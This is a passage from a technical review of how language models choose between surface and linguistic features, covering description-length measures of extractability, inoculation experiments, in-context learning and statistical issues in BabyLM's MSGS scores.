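In the number task, a few counterexamples were enough when the target feature was "contains 1", but they hardly helped when the target was a repeated number. Based on this difference, Lovering and colleagues propose that a network's choice between two features depends on how easily it can extract the target feature compared with the surface feature, and on what share of its training examples are surface-only. They predict that the easier the target feature is to extract relative to the surface feature, the fewer surface-only examples the network needs before it uses the target feature.

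Lovering and colleagues wanted to reconcile two results about BERT. A classifier that reads BERT's internal states can identify who followed whom in sentences like "the lawyer followed the judge" with more than 90% accuracy. Yet BERT trained on MultiNLI predicts that this sentence implies the judge followed the lawyer. If Lovering and colleagues are right, a network can represent a feature and still fail to rely on it because a competing feature takes less training to use.

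### Description length

Accuracy alone can't measure how easy a feature is to extract. A classifier might reach 99% on two features but need 20 examples for one and 20,000 for the other. Lovering and colleagues therefore use prequential minimum description length (MDL), which also reflects how much data the classifier needs. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, and in 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov first used it to study what networks represent.

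Imagine a sender and a receiver who have the same list of sentences, but only the sender knows which of them contain a certain feature. The sender wants to pass on these yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible:

1. Divide the list into blocks, each about as long as all the earlier blocks together.
2. Send the labels of the first block directly, at one bit each.
3. Train a classifier on all the labels sent so far. The receiver can do the same, so both sides have an identical classifier.
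4. Use the classifier to predict the next block. If it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, training a new classifier each time, until no labels remain. The description length is the total cost.

A label takes no bits to encode if the classifier is certain and right, one bit if it is guessing between two labels, and 6.6 bits if it gave the correct label a probability of 1%. Researchers calculate the total by training the classifiers and adding up the bits, without sending any labels.

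Here is an invented example with 16 sentences, where the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Labels | Surface feature: probability | Cost in bits | Target feature: probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (sent directly) | 2.0 | (sent directly) | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
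| Total | 16 | | 2.9 | | 9.5 |

The classifier learns the surface feature almost at once, so that feature has a short minimum description length (MDL). Lovering and colleagues compare the two features by the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), where s is the surface feature and t is the target feature. Here the ratio is 2.9/9.5, or about 0.3. A ratio of 1 means the features are equally easy to extract, and a higher ratio means the target feature is easier.

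The classifier is the whole network, and training can change all its weights. To measure the surface feature, it is trained to separate sentences with only the surface feature from sentences with neither feature. To measure the target feature in English sentences, it is trained to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the surface feature. Only one feature varies in each comparison.

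### The ratio in the number task

Lovering and colleagues measured these lengths for their version of the number task, where the surface feature is the presence of a 2.

| Target feature | MDL(s), thousands of bits | MDL(t), thousands of bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with the same number twice | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Same number twice in a row | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
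| First and last numbers are the same | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

These ratios fit the earlier results. An inoculation rate of 0.1% was enough for "contains 1", but with the other three features, models still made errors on target-only tests even at 50%. Errors on surface-only tests also persisted for those three until the rate was quite high.

A low ratio could explain the target-only errors, but so could the fact that the labels also fit the rule that requires both features. The labels fit that rule for "contains 1" too, yet the network learned the target rule there. So the ratio seems to affect which of the remaining rules a network adopts.

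The experiment does not show how the needed rate changes as the ratio falls, because it has no target feature with a ratio between 0.002 and 1.26. The largest lengths are also hard to interpret. Sending 200,000 labels directly would take 200,000 bits, and two of the features took more. Lovering and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and were often confident and wrong. A classifier that gave every label a probability of 50% would have needed fewer bits. The figure for "first and last numbers are the same" therefore reflects overconfidence as well as difficulty.

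### Twenty sets of English sentences

For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The target feature is always whether the sentence obeys a particular rule of English:

- **Agreement** (seven datasets): "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, but the same sentence with "wounds" is not.
- **Negative polarity items** (four datasets): words like "ever" need a negative word in the right position.
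- **Filler-gap dependencies** (nine datasets): in "I knew what he recognized yesterday", the word "what" stands in for the object of "recognized". Adding an object, as in "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday", makes the sentence ungrammatical.

The competing features include sentence length, the presence of certain words, the tense of the verb and whether the nouns are singular. Some of these require a little grammar to detect, so they are surface features only in a loose sense.

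The researchers started each dataset with 2,000 ambiguous sentences and introduced surface-only sentences at rates of 0%, 0.1% (about two sentences), 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They trained four pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, and an LSTM that was not pretrained but started from GloVe vectors. A GloVe vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. The vectors give the LSTM some information about words but none about sentence structure.

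For each model and dataset, the researchers recorded the needed rate, the lowest rate at which the model was almost perfect on the test (an F-score above 0.99). They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the datasets' ranking by needed rate with their ranking by description-length ratio. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher ratio always went with a lower needed rate.

| Model | Correlation with the ratio | With MDL(s) alone | With MDL(t) alone | Datasets on which it reached the threshold |
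|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 | 20 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 | 20 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 | 20 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 | 20 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 | 11 |

All five correlations with the ratio have the predicted sign. On datasets where the target feature was clearly easier to extract, the pretrained models learned the target rule without counterexamples.

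The pretrained models and the LSTM differed most in whether any inoculation rate was enough. Each pretrained model reached the threshold on every dataset, while the LSTM failed on nine of them even when half its training sentences were surface-only. But the LSTM could learn the target feature in isolation on only 11 of the 20 datasets. By the standard of the control tasks in MSGS, a failure on any of the other nine shows that it couldn't learn the feature, so we can't infer a preference from it. The pretrained models are also transformers rather than LSTMs, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

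T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained models. Lovering and colleagues suspect that this has little to do with its pretraining. T5's developers trained it to answer in text, but in these experiments it had to answer through an added linear classifier. So the rate of counterexamples a model needs depends partly on how researchers fine-tune it.

### What the correlations can establish

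The main weakness is that extractability is measured on data very close to the task it is supposed to predict. To compute MDL(t), the network learns to separate sentences with both features from surface-only sentences. In the ambiguous task, sentences with both features are labeled 1 and surface-only sentences are labeled 0, so the counterexamples teach the same distinction. It would not be surprising if a distinction that takes many examples to learn in one experiment also took many in the other.

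The separate correlations partly answer this objection. MDL(t), the part that may make the argument circular, predicts the needed rate poorly. MDL(s) predicts it better in every model except T5, and for RoBERTa it does almost as well as the ratio. MDL(s) is computed by having the network distinguish surface-only sentences from sentences with neither feature. Both kinds of sentence are labeled 0 in the ambiguous task, so the network never has to tell them apart there. The main finding for most of these models is therefore that a surface feature is easier to overcome when it is harder to detect.

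There are also fewer than 20 independent observations, because the datasets cover only three rules of grammar and reuse many of the same templates. The needed rate can take only seven values, which are up to ten times apart. When the researchers replaced description length with a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation with the ratio stayed between −0.56 and −0.81 for the pretrained models but disappeared for the LSTM (0.02).

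Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Features that are easy to extract may differ from others in ways that matter more, such as how often they help to predict words in ordinary text. To test this, they suggest training a network on an intermediate task such as parsing, to make syntactic features easier to extract, and then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

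Work on question answering appears to contradict the prediction. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that several shortcuts could solve. When the task was to find the answer in a passage, both models favoured looking in the first sentence over looking in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The shortcut they favoured usually had the shorter description length. On one dataset, BERT's description length was 6.3 thousand bits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked and 12.2 thousand when only word matching did. But on another dataset, RoBERTa favoured the first sentence even though word matching had the shorter description length.

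Shinoda and colleagues then varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails. The easier the shortcut was to learn, the smaller the share of such questions the models needed, whereas Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis predicts a larger share. But the needed rates in the two studies measure different things, because the studies use different criteria. Shinoda and colleagues required the models to score about equally on questions that the shortcut solves and questions that it doesn't. Questions that word matching can't solve may be inherently harder, in which case no mixture of training questions would make the scores equal. Whether an easier shortcut works, such as looking in the first sentence, has little to do with how hard the question is, so the scores can even out at a smaller share.

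### Reinforcement learning

In the experiments described so far, every training example came with a correct label. Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a text, a separate program scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same two quantities predict the result of this kind of training.

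In these experiments, GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews. It received a high reward for a positive continuation if the opening had the target feature, and for a negative continuation if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a high rating out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the surface feature was the word "review" after the rating. The training prompts had both features or neither, except for a varying share that had only the surface feature.

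| Target feature | Surface feature | Ratio | Rate needed for high reward on surface-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after the hash sign when both are present | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign at the very start | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
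| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The needed rate falls steadily as the ratio rises. Unlike the supervised number task, this experiment includes several ratios between 0.1 and 1, where most of the change happens. The top and bottom rows use the same two features with the roles reversed. GPT-2 used the hyphen whenever it was the target feature, and needed a lot of evidence to stop using it when it wasn't.

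More surface-only prompts improved results on target-only prompts in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks GPT-2 did not learn how to respond when the target feature appeared alone. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned separate responses to the three combinations it had seen. The difficulty is much the same as in the number task, because the labels again fit a rule that requires both features.

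In the space-counting task, GPT-2 also began to fail on prompts with both features when half the prompts were surface-only. Only a quarter of the training prompts in that condition called for a positive continuation, so a model that couldn't count spaces would be right three times out of four by always writing a negative one. Cruz and colleagues think GPT-2 learned to do this. The 50% in the top row may therefore overstate what GPT-2 had learned about spaces, since a model that always writes negative continuations gets every surface-only prompt right.

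They repeated the number task with a small transformer rewarded for writing rising or falling sequences of digits. With "contains 1" as the target feature, the ratio was 1.01, and the network earned more than 90% of the possible reward once the inoculation rate reached 10%. In supervised training, a rate of 0.1% had been enough for the same feature. The comparison is not clean, because the networks, vocabularies and measures of success differ, but the needed rate doesn't depend on the ratio alone.

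Cruz and colleagues excluded training runs that ended with low reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that practitioners would discard such models anyway. The results therefore describe only successful runs. With only six tasks, the order in the table is at most suggestive. Results were similar with a larger GPT-2 and in a second setting that replaced sentiment with toxicity.

### Examples in a prompt

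A large language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with prompts containing 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or topic. They then tested which rule the model followed by giving it positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, for which the two rules predict different labels.

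Both versions of the model strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. On pairs of sentences, the original model mostly followed shallow features such as word overlap, while the version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions mostly answered by whether one sentence followed from the other. Si and colleagues think this extra training may have included similar tasks.

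To test the effect of counterexamples, they changed half of the 16 examples so that only one of the two rules fitted them. When the intended rule was the less usual one, such as topic or length, the instruction-trained model followed it on 30.5% of test items before the change and about 52% after. Five exceptions could be enough for the ideal learner described earlier, but GPT-3 did little better than chance with eight.

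The effect also varied greatly between features. Eight counterexamples raised the instruction-trained model's accuracy from 29% to 66% when the task was to sort sentence pairs from MultiNLI by whether they came from government documents or fiction. Accuracy stayed at about 35% when the task was to sort them by whether the second sentence contained a negation word. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that described the two genres raised accuracy above 95%, more than any counterexamples did. Si and colleagues infer from results like these that in-context learning may partly consist of recognising a task the model already knows. If so, counterexamples would help only when they help the model recognise a familiar task.

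They note that extending extractability to prompts isn't straightforward. Description length measures how quickly training improves a classifier, and prompting involves no training. The ratios for fine-tuned models therefore can't be used to determine what rate of counterexamples a prompt needs.

More recent models behave similarly. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught several models, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes with invented names. The models in the main comparisons had between 8 and 27 billion weights. A straight line separated the classes when the pairs were plotted as points, and the researchers varied the line's angle. Each model learned either from examples in a prompt or by fine-tuning on the same examples.

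With few examples in the prompt, the models tended to draw the line close to the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number was larger. In Llama 3, the model studied most closely, this tendency was still measurable after 200 examples per class, and it was weaker with fine-tuning. The order of the examples had a more dramatic effect. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated between the two classes, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the label that came next in the alternation. The examples fitted both the alternation and the line, so the data were ambiguous in the sense used here, though nobody had chosen the order as a competing feature. More complicated repeating orders had little or no effect.

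Confavreux and colleagues' results support the broader claim that pretraining leaves a model with preferences that hundreds of examples do not fully remove. The results don't test whether extractability predicts those preferences, and the researchers did not measure description length or vary the share of counterexamples. The models in Lovering and colleagues' experiment all date from 2019 or earlier.

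### Why pretraining might lower the needed rate

If extractability determines the rate of counterexamples a model needs, pretraining could lower that rate by making target features easier to extract. This would fit the fall in RoBERTa's thresholds as the amount of pretraining text grew. But Lovering and colleagues compared different features within one pretrained model, not the same model after different amounts of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues examined the 12 RoBERTa networks and found no clear sign that features became easier to extract after the networks could detect them.

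Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, examines BERT's pretraining task, in which the network predicts hidden words by estimating how likely each word is given the rest of the sentence. Suppose the word "awful" is a surface feature for negative reviews. It is absent from "the soup was cold and the waiter ignored us", but a trained network should still give it a fairly high probability in a suitable gap. This estimate depends on the whole sentence, so a network that uses it also uses the context.

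Chiang proves that such an estimate carries at least as much information about the label as the word does, and that a classifier can learn from it at least as quickly as from the word, in the limit of many examples. Both results assume that the context fully determines the label and that the network's estimate is perfect. Pretraining would thus give the network an alternative that is as easy to use as the surface feature and less likely to mislead.

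In a small artificial task, pretraining of this sort sped up learning, as expected. When the surface feature gave the right label 96% of the time and the context had 500 possible values, two-layer networks needed an average of 1,953 training steps to reach perfect accuracy without pretraining and 857 with it. When the surface feature was uninformative, pretraining made no difference.

Chiang then tried real text. In hate speech detection, words for minority groups are a surface feature because they occur often in hateful posts but also in harmless ones. Chiang measured how often a network wrongly flagged harmless posts that contained such words.

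| Pretraining | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Ordinary masking | 25.1% |
| Masking that skips a few random words | 25.7% |
| Masking that never hides the words for minority groups | 32.5% |

Never hiding these words made the network rely on them more, as the theory predicts. But most of the benefit of pretraining remained. Pretraining without hiding the words still lowered the flagging rate by about 14 percentage points, and hiding them lowered it by a further 7. In a second task, recognising names that had not occurred in training, hiding the names accounted for an even smaller share of the gain. So this mechanism probably exists but explains only part of what pretraining does.

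It is also doubtful whether this explanation applies to MSGS. Chiang pretrained these networks on the training text of the task itself, where the words for minority groups really did go with hateful contexts. RoBERTa was pretrained on ordinary English, in which a main verb ending in "-ing" presumably does little to make "the" more likely. Its estimate for "the" would depend very little on the verb, so it's hard to see how the estimate could help RoBERTa prefer the verb. Sentence length, another feature in MSGS, is not a word. GPT-2 also learns by predicting the next word rather than hidden ones, yet it needed about as few counterexamples as BERT in Lovering and colleagues' experiment.

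In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues argue that pretrained models do better because they learn more from rare counterexamples already in the training data. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI whose second sentence only reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. This is more than the 300 or so implied by the rounded figures given earlier, but still under 0.2% of the 393,000 pairs.

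Guessing scores 50% on HANS, the test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built for the word-overlap mistake. A network with BERT's design and random starting weights scored 49.9% after training on MultiNLI, while pretrained BERT scored 62.5% and the largest RoBERTa 77.1%. The first two networks differ only in pretraining, so comparing them shows its effect more clearly than the comparison between transformers and an LSTM does.

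Tu and colleagues then removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first despite high word overlap, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and once removals reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower accuracy.

In a second, more precise experiment, the researchers trained BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning, with help from several related datasets. They removed 228 of its 364,000 question pairs, each with two questions that used the same words but differed in meaning. Accuracy on a test of word-swapped questions fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Less than 0.1% of the training data was therefore responsible for a good part of the model's ability on this test. This experiment removed counterexamples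 instead of adding them as inoculation does, so it also gives some evidence that leakage on this scale can affect a result.

Counterexamples take longer to learn than other examples. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A study that stops training early may therefore report a higher needed rate of counterexamples than one that trains for longer. The thresholds in MSGS come from models trained for five epochs.

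The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS-like examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On the word-swapped questions, it rose slowly and approached 90% only after nearly 12,000 examples. These questions are longer and have more complicated syntax, so the result is consistent with Lovering and colleagues' claim that harder target features need more evidence.

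Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models don't extrapolate to patterns missing from their fine-tuning data, which is hard to reconcile with experiments whose data contain no counterexamples. RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule about half the time in the fully ambiguous version of MSGS, and Lovering and colleagues' models needed no counterexamples when the target feature was the easier one to extract. Efficient learning from rare counterexamples can't explain a preference that appears when there are none. Extractability could explain both the efficient learning and the preference, and the networks that Warstadt and colleagues released would allow a direct test. If so, for each pair of features, MDL(s)/MDL(t) should rise with the amount of pretraining, and the rate of counterexamples needed should fall at the same point.

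## The BabyLM challenge: preference scores without inoculation

In 2023, MSGS became part of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers typically pretrain modern models on thousands of times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes three tracks. The Strict track allowed 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million, both from a fixed collection in which more than half the text is transcribed or scripted speech. The Loose track allowed 100 million words plus any amount of other data, such as music or pictures. Thirty-one teams submitted 162 models.

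The organisers announced MSGS only two weeks before the deadline, so that models tuned to the other benchmarks would gain no advantage. It counted for 20% of the overall score. The organisers used six ambiguous tasks and five control tasks, with no inoculation. The ambiguous tasks pair three linguistic features (a main verb in "-ing", an adjective and the control construction) with two surface features (the presence of "the", and "the" coming before "a"). Title case and sentence length, the surface features that competed most and least strongly with linguistic features in earlier experiments, are missing, so a BabyLM average is not comparable with an average over all 20 tasks. The organisers also dropped every sentence containing a word that occurs less than twice in the 10-million-word collection. This cut the ambiguous training sets from 10,000 sentences to between about 6,800 and 9,200.

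### Mostly negative scores

The organisers give results on each ambiguous task for 13 models: the top three in each track, the best baseline in two of the tracks, and two models with far more pretraining. Of the 78 scores, 55 are negative, as are 11 of the 13 models' average scores. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Average | Verb or "the" | Verb or word order | Adjective or "the" | Adjective or word order | Construction or "the" | Construction or word order |
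|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer (100M words) | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.35 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT (100M) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.46 | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.46 |
| ELC-BERT (10M) | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.59 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| BootBERT (100M) | −0.22 | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.34 | −0.58 | 0.37 | −0.77 |
| OPT, a baseline (100M) | −0.39 | −0.76 | −0.99 | 0.34 | −0.60 | 0.35 | −0.70 |
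| RoBERTa-base | −0.37 | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.36 | −0.57 | 0.46 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.96 | −0.19 | −0.74 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The organisers conclude that models trained at this scale tend to prefer surface features, and name ELC-BERT and Contextualizer as exceptions. ELC-BERT is a modified transformer in which each layer learns how much weight to give the output of each earlier layer. Contextualizer has an ordinary design, but its developers recombined passages from the 100 million words into new training samples 40 times.

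Both models therefore went through the same text many times, with the larger version of ELC-BERT training for more than 450 epochs. This fits the suggestion that the length of pretraining may matter as well as the number of different words. But long training was not enough by itself. BootBERT shares ELC-BERT's underlying design, LTG-BERT, and the organisers note that all models of this design have trained for many epochs.

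Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, almost always used the linguistic rule on one task and almost always used the surface rule on another. This doesn't fit the idea that more pretraining steadily strengthens the preference for linguistic features, which would have put Llama 2 ahead of every other model here. RoBERTa-base also varies between tasks. Warstadt and colleagues found that it usually chose the linguistic feature over "the", and here it leans that way for adjectives and the control construction but not for main verbs. The organisers report a single score for each model and task, so it isn't clear how much of this variation would recur in a second run.

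### Control tasks in the official averages

In the overall ranking, ELC-BERT has an MSGS score of 0.47, not 0.10, and Llama 2 has 0.26, not −0.24. The organisers calculate each benchmark's score as the mean over all its tasks, which for MSGS would include the five controls. If so, ELC-BERT would have to average about 0.91 on the controls to score 0.47 over all 11 tasks. The same calculation gives 0.87 for Llama 2 and 0.99 for Contextualizer. All three are plausible control scores, so the numbers fit this reading.

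A positive official score therefore doesn't indicate a preference for linguistic features. A model with perfect control scores would get 0.45 if it averaged zero on the ambiguous tasks, and (5 − 6)/11, or −0.09, if it always followed the surface rule on them. Including the controls also hides differences between models. The smaller ELC-BERT and BootBERT have almost the same official score (0.29 and 0.28), but they average −0.01 and −0.22 on the ambiguous tasks.

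The positive averages for specially designed networks seemed earlier to be evidence against a pretraining threshold of a billion words. Those averages are official scores of this kind. Among the models with detailed results, only ELC-BERT and Contextualizer score above zero on the ambiguous tasks alone, and ELC-BERT's developers did not reproduce its score when they repeated the fine-tuning.

### Repeated runs

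Samuel, who developed BootBERT, fine-tuned several BabyLM networks 15 times on each ambiguous task, using five random seeds at each of three learning rates. He left the control tasks out of the averages. His results below are divided by 100 to match the usual scale.

| Network | 100 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT | −0.43 ± 0.11 | −0.43 ± 0.35 |
| OPT | −0.44 ± 0.09 | −0.64 ± 0.10 |
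| T5 | −0.57 ± 0.07 | −0.68 ± 0.07 |
| RoBERTa | −0.66 ± 0.27 | −0.67 ± 0.12 |
| BootBERT | −0.68 ± 0.13 | −0.77 ± 0.10 |

All ten averages are clearly negative. Pretraining on ten times as much text made no difference for LTG-BERT or RoBERTa and a modest difference for the others. The LTG-BERT and BootBERT networks pretrained on 10 million words were also smaller, so both network size and the amount of text changed for them.

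The standard deviations in the table describe how much scores vary between runs on a typical task, not how uncertain the overall average is. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) lists means and standard deviations for each task. RoBERTa's six standard deviations at 100 million words are 0.41, 0.13, 0.34, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.19. Their root mean square is 0.27, which matches the table, and the same calculation gives the table's figures for OPT and T5. If the tasks vary independently, the average over six tasks has a standard deviation of 0.27/√6, or about 0.11, between sets of runs, and the mean of 15 such sets has one of about 0.03. LTG-BERT's lead of 0.23 over RoBERTa at 100 million words is therefore too large to attribute to chance in fine-tuning. It could still reflect chance in pretraining, because each figure comes from one pretrained network.

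A single figure for the spread also doesn't show which tasks are unstable. The spread of 0.35 for LTG-BERT at 10 million words comes almost entirely from the task that pairs the main verb with "the", where the standard deviation is 0.80, compared with 0.21 or less on each of the other five tasks.

Samuel, Charpentier and Wold saw the effect of this instability in their later study of networks that look up related text during pretraining. To test these networks without the lookup, they replaced it with a simple extra layer. They also added this layer to ordinary networks, where it should make no difference. The average score of the largest ordinary network still rose from −0.47 to −0.40, which they attribute to the high variation of MSGS results. This rise of 0.07 is about as large as the difference between their largest and smallest ordinary networks, so their evidence that size affects the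 preference is weaker than it first appears.

### Two tasks with an average near zero

Charpentier and Samuel fine-tuned the larger ELC-BERT nine times per task. Its average score was very close to zero on two tasks, but for different reasons.

| Task | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb or "the" | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Adjective or "the" | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The standard deviation of 0.88 on the main-verb task requires scores near both ends of the scale, since nine scores between −0.5 and 0.5 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.53. Some runs of the same pretrained network must have followed the linguistic rule almost perfectly and others the surface rule, so the mean does not describe any of them. On the adjective task, every run scored fairly close to zero, so each run either mixed the two rules or guessed.

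Some scores cluster about halfway between zero and an extreme. When adjectives compete with word order, the larger LTG-BERT averages −0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and ELC-BERT averages −0.57 with 0.03. Three variants of ELC-BERT score between −0.45 and −0.48, also with little spread. A network would consistently score −0.5 if it followed the surface rule on about three quarters of the test sentences and the linguistic rule on the rest. Such close agreement between runs suggests a cause in the test sentences, such as a group of templates in which one of the features is harder to detect. Confirming this would require scores for each template, not just the published averages.

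The unstable main-verb task also strongly affects comparisons between models. ELC-BERT's overall average in these runs was −0.26, compared with −0.42 for LTG-BERT, and Charpentier and Samuel report that a significance test favours ELC-BERT. But about three quarters of the difference comes from the main-verb task with "the", where LTG-BERT averages −0.72 and ELC-BERT's runs are split between the two rules. The change in design seems to have made the linguistic rule common on this task, but not reliable. On the control construction with "the", ELC-BERT leans further towards the surface feature than LTG-BERT (−0.64 compared with −0.42).

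Some of the averages include tasks that Warstadt and colleagues would have excluded. The larger LTG-BERT scores 0.65 on the control for adjectives and 0.50 on the control for word order, both below their threshold of 0.7. Removing every task that involves either feature leaves only two of the six and changes the average from −0.42 to −0.57. The smaller set isn't clearly fairer, though, because LTG-BERT scores −0.86 when word order competes with the control construction, which it could hardly do without detecting word order or something closely related to it.

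### Choosing a run by its test score

Samuel repeated the evaluation partly because the official software used the same sentences for validation and testing. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, or to decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final measurement. If the two sets are identical, the final score is partly a result of choosing the settings that scored well on those same sentences.

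When scores vary this much, keeping only the best run can greatly inflate the reported score. Suppose a network follows the linguistic rule in half its runs and the surface rule in the other half, so its average score is zero. Someone who fine-tunes it five times and keeps the best run will report a score near +1 unless all five runs follow the surface rule. The chance of this high score is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If each run has only a 20% chance of following the linguistic rule, the chance is still about 67%.

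A separate validation set would not solve this problem, as it would in most benchmarks, if the validation sentences were also disambiguating and had linguistic labels. In the example, a run that scored near +1 on one set of such sentences would also score near +1 on another, so choosing by validation score would still select the linguistic runs. The researcher would in effect be using disambiguating examples to choose the rule, although none appeared in the training set. To avoid this, researchers can choose settings using ambiguous sentences, for which both rules give the correct labels, or report every run, as Samuel does.

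For the five networks with both kinds of result, the official average on the ambiguous tasks is higher than the average of the repeated runs.

| Network | Official average | Average of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (100M words) | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| ELC-BERT (10M) | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| BootBERT (100M) | −0.22 | −0.68 |
| OPT (100M) | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| OPT (10M) | −0.45 | −0.64 |

Selection would produce this pattern but can't fully explain it. On the main-verb task with "the", the smaller ELC-BERT has an official score of 0.95, while its repeated runs average −0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Choosing the best of many such runs would not give 0.95. The official result probably came from different fine-tuning settings, and if so, the settings alone can move a network from one end of the scale to the other. A small spread between runs shows only that the result is stable for the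 settings tried.

Participants could choose their own fine-tuning settings. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) used the default learning rate of 0.00005 for one of their two models, with batches of 64 and at most ten epochs. For the other, they doubled the learning rate and trained for five epochs to save time. They note that searching for better settings could have improved their results. Samuel used learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00003, batches of 16 and five epochs, roughly following Warstadt and colleagues. Differences between models' official scores therefore reflect differences in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in how much each team searched for better settings.

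Replacing ELC-BERT's official average on the ambiguous tasks with the average from the repeated runs would lower its MSGS score by about 0.20 and its overall competition score from 0.74 to about 0.70, which is BootBERT's official overall score. BootBERT's score would also fall if it were recalculated the same way.

### Scores near −1

More runs and fixed settings would make the scores more reliable, but models scoring at or near −1 still couldn't be ranked without inoculation. On the main-verb task with "the", six of the 13 models with detailed results score −0.99 or −1.00.

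The problem is clearest for Llama 2. It scores −0.96 on the main-verb task with word order, and the OPT baseline scores −0.99. The OPT baseline has 125 million weights and was pretrained on 100 million words, while Llama 2 has over 500 times as many weights and more than 10,000 times as much pretraining text. Their scores don't show whether the two models would need similar numbers of exceptions to switch rules.

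The scores are much less crowded on some other tasks. When the two features are adjectives and "the", the 13 models' scores range from −0.66 to 0.46. The averages can therefore still differ, but for models near −1 on the main-verb tasks, the differences come from the remaining tasks.

### Reasons to leave inoculation out

Leaving out inoculation reduces the number of fine-tuning runs a competition needs. The BabyLM selection requires 11 runs per model. Adding the three inoculation rates used by Warstadt and colleagues would raise this to 29, and the total for the 162 models from 1,782 to 4,698. With 15 repetitions of each run, as in Samuel's evaluation, a single model would need 435 runs instead of 165. Many participants had little computing power, and the organisers wanted to make pretraining research possible on a university budget. Because the scores are so unstable, it may be better to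 use extra runs for repetition than for more inoculation rates.

The ambiguous test also measures a model's preference more directly. If a model follows the linguistic rule without having seen any exceptions, its preference must come from its design, its pretraining or chance in fine-tuning. After inoculation, the result also depends on how well the model learns from rare examples. Tu and colleagues found that pretraining improves this ability, so two models with the same initial preference could need different numbers of exceptions. The score without inoculation is the relevant one for comparing models with children who hear no disambiguating sentences.

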